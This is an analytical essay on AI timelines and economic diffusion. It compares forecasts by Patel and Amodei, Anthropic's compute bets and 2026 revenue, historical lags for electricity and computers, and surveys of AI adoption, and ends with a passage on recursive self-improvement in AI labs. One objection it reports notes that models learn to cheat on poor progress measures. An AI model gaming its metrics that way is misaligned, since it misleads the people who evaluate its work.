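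Patel thinks AI research needs a gift for new concepts even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value new concepts more than settling many conjectures. AI companies mostly want a training method that gives measurably better results, whether or not anyone can explain why. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields can achieve a lot in that work. He also cites signs that companies already rely on AI for research. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

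This reverses what Patel said in December. Some people had told him that models trained on narrow skills could automate AI research, and that the automated researchers would find an algorithm for learning on the job. Patel compared the plan to the old joke about a shop that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. Researchers had been looking for such an algorithm for most of a century, and he thought it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would find it.

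Patel still thinks the models can't learn, and in his replies to critics he calls them worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. However, he now thinks skill at AI research alone is enough. If that skill produced as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-6, the resulting systems could have the general abilities that today's lack.

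One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in AI research is defining a good measure of progress, since models learn to cheat on bad ones. Patel answered that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Epoch's results give Wu some support, because the models did worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, and AI researchers do a lot of both. However, Epoch doesn't train leading models, and work inside an AI company may offer more results that a computer can check.

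The first step of Patel's old argument has held up well. Tests with little institutional friction showed that AI was not good enough for most of the work in 2025, and Epoch's tests show that it still falls short of an employee's standard. Patel has abandoned the second step, from missing abilities to a distant date. He now thinks a world could be a year or two from superintelligence while most offices look much as they did, which moves him from the 20% row towards the 70% row in the invented calculation. That change alone would raise the chance of short timelines after a quiet year from 12% to as much as 33%, without counting what he learned from mathematics.

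If AI does equal the best experts by 2030 and firms find it easier to take on than a person, as Patel's hiring comparison implies, its effects on office work should follow closely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees with Patel and expects adoption to be fast but not instant. Adoption could well be slower than either expects in medicine, where even an excellent foreign surgeon has to requalify.

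## The case that adoption will be fast but not instant

Dario Amodei expects AI to be as capable as a Nobel Prize winner within a few years, with a further delay, probably of a year or two, before it earns trillions of dollars. He explained why in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. As head of Anthropic, he has to act on this forecast, because he must order computing power long before he knows how much customers will want.

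### Two curves

Amodei describes one fast exponential curve for what models can do and a second, slightly later one for their spread through the economy. He places himself between two views that he admits to caricaturing. In one, adoption takes so long that progress in AI hardly matters. In the other, AI starts improving itself and almost immediately builds structures around the sun.

The first curve leads to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He means AI that intellectually equals or surpasses Nobel Prize winners, can use the same software as an office worker, and can interact with the physical world. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. He assigned half of the remaining 10% to upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the factories making advanced chips. He assigned the rest to the possibility that AI never fully masters work that is hard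 to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

On a hunch, he also gave about even odds that the geniuses would arrive within one to three years, which means by early 2029. Taken literally, 50% by early 2029 and 90% by 2036 leave a 40% chance that they arrive between those dates. The numbers are rough, since later in the conversation he put the ten-year chance at 95% or 99%.

Amodei was less sure about the second curve. He thought trillions in revenue might follow the geniuses by one or two years, and possibly by as many as five, though he was sceptical of that. He found it hard to imagine the trillions not arriving before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, the geniuses appear in 2028 and the revenue follows two years later. A five-year delay would push the revenue back to 2033, a possibility that still matters when he decides how much to spend.

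### Selling to a large company

Amodei's main example of delay is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can set it up easily, but a large food company adopts such products many months later than enthusiasts and small start-ups do. The company's lawyers have to approve the tool, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to give every developer an account and the right permissions.

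Managers also need persuading. Executives who don't follow AI closely must decide that spending, say, $50 million makes sense. Then they have to explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan how 3,000 developers will start using the tool. Old software causes smaller delays. For example, a firm's program for checking code before release may no longer fit the new way of working, and although the AI could rewrite that program, somebody has to tell it to.

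When Patel raised his hiring argument, Amodei replied that diffusion lag is real and doesn't come only from weaknesses in the models. But he agreed that today's models are not AGI, and said that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know. Patel accepted that adoption might cause a slight slowdown. They disagree much more about how quickly firms would adopt a truly capable model than about present models.

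Claude Code is easy to adopt because programmers need no licence to use it and can test what it produces, so a delay of many months is probably near the minimum for a large firm. But Amodei says many companies have taken shortcuts in their usual procurement because they found the tool so productive, which suggests some of the delay shrinks as products improve.

Buying a tool is also only the adoption stage. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick 2026) describes companies that have adopted AI aggressively. In almost all of them, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, finishing projects that used to take dozens of people months. So far the main result for the companies has been political infighting, because nobody knows how to coordinate the other departments with these teams. Mollick relies on what executives say, and multiples that large are hard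 to verify. But if the pattern is common, a firm's spending on AI can rise long before the firm reorganises, and Amodei's date for revenue will come before most people notice a change.

### Medicine and growth

Amodei expects longer delays in medicine, a theme of his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He told Patel that the arrival of powerful AI is only the "starting gun" for curing diseases, because somebody still has to make the biological discovery, manufacture the drug and take it through the regulatory process. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. Polio persists in remote places decades after scientists developed a vaccine, though Amodei regards polio as the most difficult case.

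Patel pointed out that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work, so better drugs would save a lot of time. Amodei said he had made the same point in the essay, and that he expects trials to go much faster than they do now, within limits. A higher success rate doesn't by itself shorten a trial, however. Suppose a company now runs ten six-year trials for each drug that works, and AI raises the success rate to one in two. The company will get five times as many drugs from the same number of trials, but the first will still take six years unless regulators accept shorter trials.

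Amodei expects the whole economy to grow by perhaps 10 to 20% a year. Cotra's definition of transformative AI starts at about the top of that range. Amodei would add another year or two for robotics. He also worries that growth could reach 50% in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, while the rest of the world grows little faster than it does now.

### Buying compute for an uncertain date

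A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so in early 2026 Amodei had to decide how much compute, or computing power, Anthropic would have in 2027. By his round numbers, annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing about tenfold in each of the previous two years. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To prepare, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027, which would be a commitment of $5 trillion over five years.

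The table shows how much of the first year's bill revenue would cover if growth fell short.

| Growth from $10 billion | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Share of the $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 100% |
| Just under ninefold a year | $89 billion | $800 billion | 80% |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | 25% |
| Tenfold a year, but starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% |

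Amodei said that even at $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The example is harsh because it assumes the compute bill takes up all the revenue Anthropic hopes for. A company with too much compute might also resell some of it, though few would want to buy if demand for AI had fallen short of everyone's expectations. Still, the last row shows why a forecaster who is confident about the technology might hold back. Even if the AI were exactly as good as he expected, a one-year delay in adoption would ruin him.

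He therefore chose to buy enough compute to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted that he might have to turn customers away. In his simplified model, an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, because paying customers use compute that would otherwise have gone to research, and a loss when it has overestimated demand.

### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

Demand for Anthropic's products grew much faster in the first quarter than Amodei had planned for. Revenue and usage roughly tripled, a rate that would multiply them by 80 over a full year. VentureBeat reported that annualised revenue had reached $30 billion. Amodei blamed the growth for Anthropic's shortage of compute, which Fortune (2026) reported had pushed the company to partner with a rival, Elon Musk. Annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune.

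Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Its securities filing gives revenue of $11.6 billion and $17 billion for those quarters, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Annualised revenue was $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

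Steady tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have produced about $26 billion by the end of May and $68 billion by the end of October. Anthropic was still ahead of that curve in the autumn, but by much less than in the spring. Since May, its revenue has grown at a little under fourfold a year. At that rate it would reach about $100 billion at the end of December, as in Amodei's example, but only about $370 billion a year later. If he had ordered $1 trillion of compute a year for the end of 2027, Anthropic would now be heading for bankruptcy.

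Buying too little compute was also expensive. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to compute it had not secured in advance, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. The loss followed a profit of $974 million. So a company that had underestimated demand made a loss, whereas Amodei's model predicts a profit. The loss is a poor measure of the effect of buying too little, because Nolan also reports $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, far more than the whole loss. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges, fell only from 19% to 15%.

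Revenue is better evidence of diffusion than the surveys of who has tried AI, because it partly reflects how much customers use it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. But one company's sales also depend on its supply and its rivals. The compute shortage probably held Anthropic's sales down in the spring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower third quarter largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's in quality. If so, some customers may have used a different AI instead of using AI less.

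Customers can also spend heavily before they benefit. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use with little or no notice, and $81 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of the world economy. Anthropic's growth shows that businesses can start paying for AI very quickly. This is strong evidence against decades of delay at the adoption stage, but much weaker evidence about how long businesses will take to reorganise.

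### What cautious buying reveals

Patel thought Amodei's caution about buying compute suggested that he believed the country of geniuses was a long way off. If Amodei really expected it within three years, Patel argued, he should want as much compute as he could get. Even if a bank or a drug company refused to use the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or Anthropic could have them do AI research.

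The inference is weaker than it looks, because a bet on revenue succeeds only if the AI arrives and the revenue follows in time. Suppose a company is 80% sure that the AI will exist by the end of 2027, and thinks that if it does, there is an even chance of large revenues by the end of 2028. If the company orders compute that only those revenues can pay for, it has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of bankruptcy, so it should order less even though it is confident about the technology.

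Amodei also argued that extra research compute brings diminishing returns. Raising spending from $300 billion to $1 trillion a year would help, but he doubted it would help enough to justify the risk. He said the industry as a whole was already building on the scale Patel had in mind. He estimated it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly triple that each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 to $4.5 trillion a year.

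A company's spending also depends on what it can afford to lose. Fortune reported in February that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion. Their executives may have longer timelines than Amodei, but their companies have other businesses to fall back on if they are wrong. Anthropic's spending also depends on lenders. According to Epoch AI, Google and the chip company Broadcom have promised to absorb part of the losses on some of Anthropic's compute if Anthropic stops paying, which makes the debt cheaper and attracts more investors.

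By November, Anthropic had committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is around $108 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $81 billion in October. The company needs to keep growing, but by far less than tenfold a year. Its spending fits Amodei's stated view, but it would also fit the views of a chief executive who expected the geniuses in 2035 and good sales of ordinary AI until then, so it isn't evidence for Amodei's capability date.

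Amodei did not really answer Patel's point about new companies. A firm founded and run by AI would have no old software or sceptical managers, so it could avoid most of the delays in the Claude Code example. It would still need customers, permits and often factories. If such firms could take business from slower competitors, the lag might be shorter than Amodei expects, at least in industries that are easy to enter.

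### Bottlenecks and commercial interest

Kapoor and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to remove bottlenecks. They cite the prediction that the next few years will bring a century of progress, and link it to Amodei's essay.

This is an unfair description of what he told Patel. He talked at length about procurement, drug trials and vaccines, and complained only that "diffusion" had become a buzzword for people who want to dismiss AI. But he also said that once AI models are building their successors and everything else, the whole economy will move at about the same pace, which does sound like the view Kapoor and colleagues criticise. He never explained why the obstacles he had listed would take one or two years to overcome when similar ones have often taken decades. His best evidence was Anthropic's own sales, mostly of a product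 that is unusually easy to adopt.

He also has a commercial interest in the forecast. The prospect of trillions before 2030 helps a company raise money, and the company can cite a short diffusion lag to explain to investors why the trillions haven't arrived yet. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

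When Patel brought up the METR trial, in which developers felt faster but weren't, Amodei answered that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to have time for tools that don't work, and that it sees the results every few months when it releases a model. That is a reasonable argument for trusting Anthropic's judgement about programming tools, but not about revenue in 2030, because the company could be wrong about that for years before anything corrected it. Anthropic was more restrained in its filing, where investors can sue over misleading statements. Kahn quotes the company as expecting its growth rate "to decline over time".

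## How AI's spread compares with earlier technologies

Amodei's delay of one or two years would be very short by historical standards. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known comparison in 1990, when computers seemed to be doing nothing for productivity. He pointed out that American factories had bought electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, and argued that offices were at a similar stage with computers. David restated the argument with ten more years of evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

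### Forty years of electric motors

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached 11% in 1904, about half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

The large productivity gains came only at the end. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929 (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*).

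In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long shafts, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shafts ran, and the walls had to be strong enough to support the shafts. At first, owners mostly kept this arrangement and used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) estimates that energy made up just 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this change could save owners only a little.

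Factory owners gained much more from electric motors when they gave each machine its own. They could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, so that materials no longer went back and forth. Moving materials had taken more than a fifth of the average factory's wages. Buildings could be lighter, and managers could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But all this required a new or rebuilt factory, and it didn't pay to scrap an old one that still worked. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is using AI much as those owners first used motors.

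Reorganisation explains only part of the forty-year lag. David and Wright explain that electricity became much cheaper only after 1914 to 1917, once utilities had built large stations and regional networks, which they could do partly because they had escaped regulation by town governments. The end of mass immigration also made hourly wages 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, which gave owners a new reason to save labour. In 1881 nobody could buy cheap grid power to run a factory on separate motors. Measured from when they could, the lag was nearer ten or fifteen years. Measuring AI's lag from the release of ChatGPT is a similar mistake if the AI that could do the work doesn't exist yet.

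Records from individual factories help to separate the causes. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied North Carolina, where 5% of textile mills used electricity in 1905 and 83% did in 1926. Factories that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that didn't, so owners who waited were missing a real gain. Factories were more likely to electrify if they:

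- had been using steam and not water power, in which owners had sunk more money;
- belonged to corporations, which could probably raise money more easily than partnerships could;
- stood within about 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant.

Distance and finance matter much less for AI than they did for earlier technologies, because firms can use it over their existing internet connections and pay by the month. Sunk investment in old software, records and routines still matters.

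### Computers and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3% a year from 1950 to 1972. The economist Paul David thought it was too early to expect much productivity growth from computers, because by the late 1980s they had spread about as far through the economy as electricity had through factories around 1900.

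David also described how personal computers created new work. Someone writing a business letter now had to choose a format, follow the company's style sheet and save a copy in the right place, while someone else maintained the file server. The letter looked better but might have cost more to produce. Productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s, roughly as David had hoped, but slowed again in the following decade.

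Part of the delay may be an accounting illusion. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) starts from the fact that a new general-purpose technology needs a lot of investment that official statistics mostly miss, such as redesigning processes and training staff. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work. The statistics show 100 workers making 90 units a day, so productivity appears to have fallen by 10%, although the ten were building something valuable.

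The following year, all 100 are back in production and the new process lets them make 115 units. Productivity now appears to have risen 15% above its original level with no investment. The statistics understate productivity while the firm is building the new process and overstate it afterwards, so a graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a model to estimate the missing investment in research, software and computer hardware. By their measure, US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. Software was still having a substantial effect, and AI was having a small but growing one.

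The J-curve is a good reason not to treat flat productivity as proof that a technology has failed, but a useless technology would also leave productivity flat. Someone who explains every disappointing year as the low point of the J-curve should be able to show evidence of the hidden investment, such as how many people firms have moved from ordinary work to redesigning it.

### How lags have shrunk

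*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Indonesia was about 131 years behind Britain in steam and motor ships, but Vietnam was only 11 years behind the United States in computers. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that countries' levels of use converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones.

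The average lag of 45 years is a poor forecast for AI in rich countries. It includes many poor countries and some very old technologies, and it measures when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most firms there depend on it. By that standard, generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) reached much of the world within months of ChatGPT's release. The trend towards shorter lags is more useful, but it also reflects arrival more than extent of use. Comin and colleagues found that how heavily countries use a typical technology varies about five times as much as their income per person.

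### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It asks whether the business has used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Bureau's results as tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

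The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. Until November 2025, it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. A graph that joins the results from before and after that change shows a sudden jump caused by the new wording. Willison (2026) noticed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" in October 2026, after an executive order. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

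Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In 2023 they expected the share of businesses using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and actual use has since matched or slightly exceeded that.

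New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only reluctant users remain. If the past year's growth continued along such a curve, half of US firms would use AI by early 2029 and 90% by about 2033. This is a rough extrapolation from less than a year of data. It also counts firms that use AI at all, however little, and Comin and colleagues found that technologies don't follow this curve when one measures how much people use them.

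The best data series on workers is Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which is based on a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask employed people whether they use generative AI for their job, and estimate the hours of use and the time saved. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that 45.2% used it for work in May 2026. In August, the share was 40.5%. One quarter is too short to establish a downward trend, especially as the Census Bureau's figure for firms rose over the same summer.

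Executives report much wider use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The Atlanta Fed surveyed American executives in November 2025 and found, after weighting each firm by its number of employees, that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used some kind of AI.

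| Who answered | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, autumn 2026 | Any use in the last two weeks | 25% of firms |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees, autumn 2026 | Any use in the last two weeks | 41% of firms |
| US executives, November 2025 | Any use by the firm | Firms with 78% of the labour force |
| US workers, August 2026 | Any use of generative AI for the job | 40.5% of workers |
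| US workers, August 2026 | Time spent using it | 5.3% of all work hours |
| US workers, August 2026 | Time saved | 2.1% of all work hours |

### Why the figures differ

Most of these numbers are compatible. Imagine an economy with nine firms of ten people each and one firm of 910. Only the large firm uses AI, a third of its staff use it, and each of them spends two hours of a 40-hour week on it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of people work at a firm that uses it, 30% of workers use it, and it takes up 1.5% of working hours, so an optimist and a sceptic could cite different figures that are both true.

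*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares surveys that put AI adoption at 18% and 78% at the end of 2025. Allen thinks the main reason for the gap is probably that a small number of large firms provide most of the jobs. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of American firms but provide 56% of jobs, while those with fewer than 50 make up 95% and provide only 27%. The wording of the survey questions also matters, and executives may feel some pressure to say that they are using AI.

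Any of these measures can make AI use look deeper than it is. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The tracker's August figures imply that the average worker who used generative AI spent about five hours of a 40-hour week with it and saved about two hours.

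Even that average is misleading, because the time savings are concentrated among a few workers. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer. About 55% of workers did not use AI regularly, while the 9% who saved at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the total hours saved.

Records of chatbot conversations provide a different measure of AI use. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work they involve, so it doesn't rely on people's memories. But it covers only one company's users, and it can't show how many people do the same work without AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared data of this kind from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with survey answers and found that the four sources agreed poorly about which tasks people use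 AI for. One reason is that a program that classifies conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation. It may label a lawyer's work on a contract as editing, when the lawyer would call it drafting a legal document.

The researchers surveyed workers about each of the main tasks in their jobs, and they call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But according to the St. Louis Fed's summary, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

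If some people use AI for a task and others with much the same job don't, the limits of the model's ability can't be the only reason for low use. AI use is also much higher in the United States than in Europe, although many of the same models are on sale in both. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute an important share of the difference to the kinds of workers and firms in each place. They also find that use is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. Today's models are still too weak for many jobs, but employers also aren't using everything the models can do.

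The revenue of AI companies has grown far faster than any of these measures of use, partly because a programmer who runs agents all day may spend thousands of times as much as a clerk who asks one question a week. Revenue also differs from output. When a bank pays Anthropic $1 million, Anthropic's revenue rises by that amount, but the economy as a whole gains only if the bank gets more done as a result. Somebody who uses a free chatbot to solve a problem at work may produce more without adding to revenue.

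### Jobs and productivity

When the Census Bureau surveyed businesses between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

Most of those businesses are small and many don't use AI, so the result doesn't rule out large cuts at a few big employers. However, nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey also reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. Anyone who thinks AI will equal the best human experts by 2030 would expect much larger changes. But these forecasts reflect what managers are planning for, so they aren't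 much evidence about what AI companies will build.

Denmark has better data on pay, because researchers there can link survey answers to official records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots ought to affect, including journalists, teachers and software developers. Users said they saved about 3% of their time. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable change in pay or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects of more than one or two percent. This is strong evidence about chatbots up to 2024, but not about the agents that firms began using later.

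In the Census Bureau's working paper, firms were more likely to have cut jobs if they had put AI into many business functions and invested in their operations, which hints at where effects will appear first. Once the researchers controlled for both, individual workers' use of AI for their tasks made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, but it fits David's account of electricity, in which the effects followed the redesign of factories rather than the purchase of motors.

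Productivity is harder to interpret. If workers had spent every saved hour on equally valuable work, the 2.1% time saving in the tracker would have raised output per hour by about 2% since ChatGPT appeared, or a little over half a percentage point a year. Official US figures show a speed-up of about that size. Output per hour grew a little over 2% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with about 1.5% in the five years before the pandemic.

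The match is only weak evidence that AI has raised productivity. Productivity growth has often changed by half a point for other reasons, and nine in ten executives saw no effect at their own firms. The estimate also depends on workers' guesses about how much time they saved, and METR's 2025 trial showed that even experienced programmers can guess wrong. The data are consistent with either a small gain from AI or none.

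### The race with the personal computer

People often cite a comparison with personal computers as proof that AI is spreading unusually fast. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after the first mass-market model. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported that the share of adults using generative AI had risen to 45% by late 2024. By August 2026, it had reached 60.8%. The tracker now estimates that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took.

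Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparing AI's adoption with that of computers ignores hours of use and cost. An early office computer cost thousands of dollars, so a firm that bought one usually intended someone to work on it, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. The two groups of "users" therefore differ, and computers might well have been ahead in hours of use the same number of years after their introduction.

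The objection about hours is sound, as the tracker's figure of 5.3% of working time shows. AI's low cost doesn't make its spread any less rapid, but it does make the first stage of adoption a weak guide to later ones. A firm that spent heavily on computers had shown that it was willing to change something, but staff can use free chatbots without their firm having decided anything.

### Choosing a reference class

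People who expect different lags often start from different past cases. The table shows four of these cases and what each would imply if AI that can do most office work first existed in 2030.

| Past case | Start and finish | Lag | Implied impact date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | First power stations to the productivity surge | About 40 years | 2070 |
| Personal computers | First mass-market model to faster productivity growth | About 15 years | 2045 |
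| Smartphones | First iPhone to ownership by half of US adults | About 6 years | 2036 |
| New staff | First day to doing the job well | Up to a year | 2031 |

Suppose two forecasters agree about when the AI will exist but disagree about what its spread will resemble. The first gives electricity and personal computers 40% each, and smartphones and new staff 10% each, so should put the chance of an impact by 2040 at 20%. The second gives electricity 10%, computers 20%, smartphones 30% and new staff 40%, so should put it at 70%.

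The lags differ partly because they have different endpoints. The first two end with an effect on productivity, while the third ends when half of adults own the device, which may have changed little about how firms work. The lags for electricity and computers would also be shorter if they were measured by ownership alone. The starting point also matters. Computers were in use for decades before the personal computer, so a forecaster who starts with the mainframe gets a lag of about 40 years, similar to that for electricity.

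Smartphone adoption is a reasonable guide to how fast individuals will take up an AI product, but a poor guide to how fast an insurer will change the way it settles claims. Personal computers seem the closest of the three technologies for changes like the insurer's, because firms had to adapt the same kinds of office work to them. However, AI can spread through existing equipment, which firms had to buy when they adopted computers.

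Patel's hiring comparison suggests that new staff are the natural comparison for AI that can learn a job as people do. Today's AI can't, which may be why its spread looks more like that of a tool. But a technology that changes enough can move from one class to another. If chatbots spread like computers until 2030 and AI then learns to do whole jobs, forecasters could not rely on the lag measured for chatbots to predict how fast the new AI would spread.

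### Whether AI can install itself

The best argument for a short lag is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can do some of the work of its own adoption. Electricity did not help the owner of a water-powered mill pay for the change. An AI agent can already write code to connect two old programs, sort a firm's records and explain the next step to a new user. Each improvement in AI should make the next system easier to install.

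How much time this saves depends on what causes the delay. Suppose an insurer needs 24 months to hand claims over to AI: ten for technical work, eight for getting approval from lawyers and regulators, and six for retraining staff and redesigning jobs. If AI makes the technical work five times faster, that part takes two months and the whole project takes 16. Even if AI did the technical work instantly, the project would still take 14 months. To finish much sooner, the insurer would have to speed up approvals and retraining.

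AI might help there too, by drafting the documents lawyers need or by taking over jobs as they are, which would make retraining unnecessary. Bick and colleagues found that clerical workers use AI less than their tasks would suggest, and suggest that privacy rules and limited technical skills may be among the reasons. A better model could make up for limited skills, but clerks would still need permission to upload customers' files.

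New firms could avoid much of the delay, just as a manufacturer building a new plant in the 1920s could plan it around electric motors from the start. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms were more likely to use AI. But new firms may not displace established ones quickly. Old factories survived for decades alongside better ones because their buildings and machines were already paid for.

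Forty years looks too long for AI in office work, because much of electricity's delay came from the slow growth of the grid, and most offices already have the equipment they need for AI. A year or two looks too short for most large firms, given that AI use still takes up about 5% of working hours nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. A lag of five to fifteen years seems a fair starting point for AI that firms have to fit into existing jobs. The lag might be much shorter for AI that could learn those jobs unaided, but no past technology is a good guide to how much shorter.

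## Whether AI research can speed up before the wider economy does

Ordinary offices may need five to fifteen years to make good use of AI, but that delays the next model only if AI companies need those offices to build it. A company that could make much better AI with just its own staff, models and computers might reach superintelligence while most law firms were still deciding how to use AI. If the company needs its customers' experience or money, slow adoption delays more capable AI as well as its effects on the economy.

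The four positions divide most sharply over this point. Forecasters use the term recursive self-improvement for AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The AI Futures Project bases its dates on it. Patel moved his forecast to 2030 because of it, although he thinks no better of AI as an office worker than he did before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people worry about it too much, but he reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on it.

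### The loop inside the company

An AI company can develop and test ways to make training more efficient without involving customers at any step. A researcher has an idea, and someone writes the code to try it on a small model, runs the experiment on the company's chips and works out what the result means. If the idea still helps at a larger scale, it goes into the next model. AI already does much of the coding and some of the other work. If the next model does these jobs better, researchers can test more ideas each month, and the model after that comes sooner.

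In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

AI can speed up AI research without progress accelerating indefinitely, because researchers find the easy ideas first. In the invented example below, each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, but the next one takes more work to develop. The table shows how long each generation takes.

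| Generation | If each needs 1.5 times the work of the last | If each needs 2.5 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 15 months |
| Third | 7 months | 19 months |
| Fourth | 5 months | 23 months |

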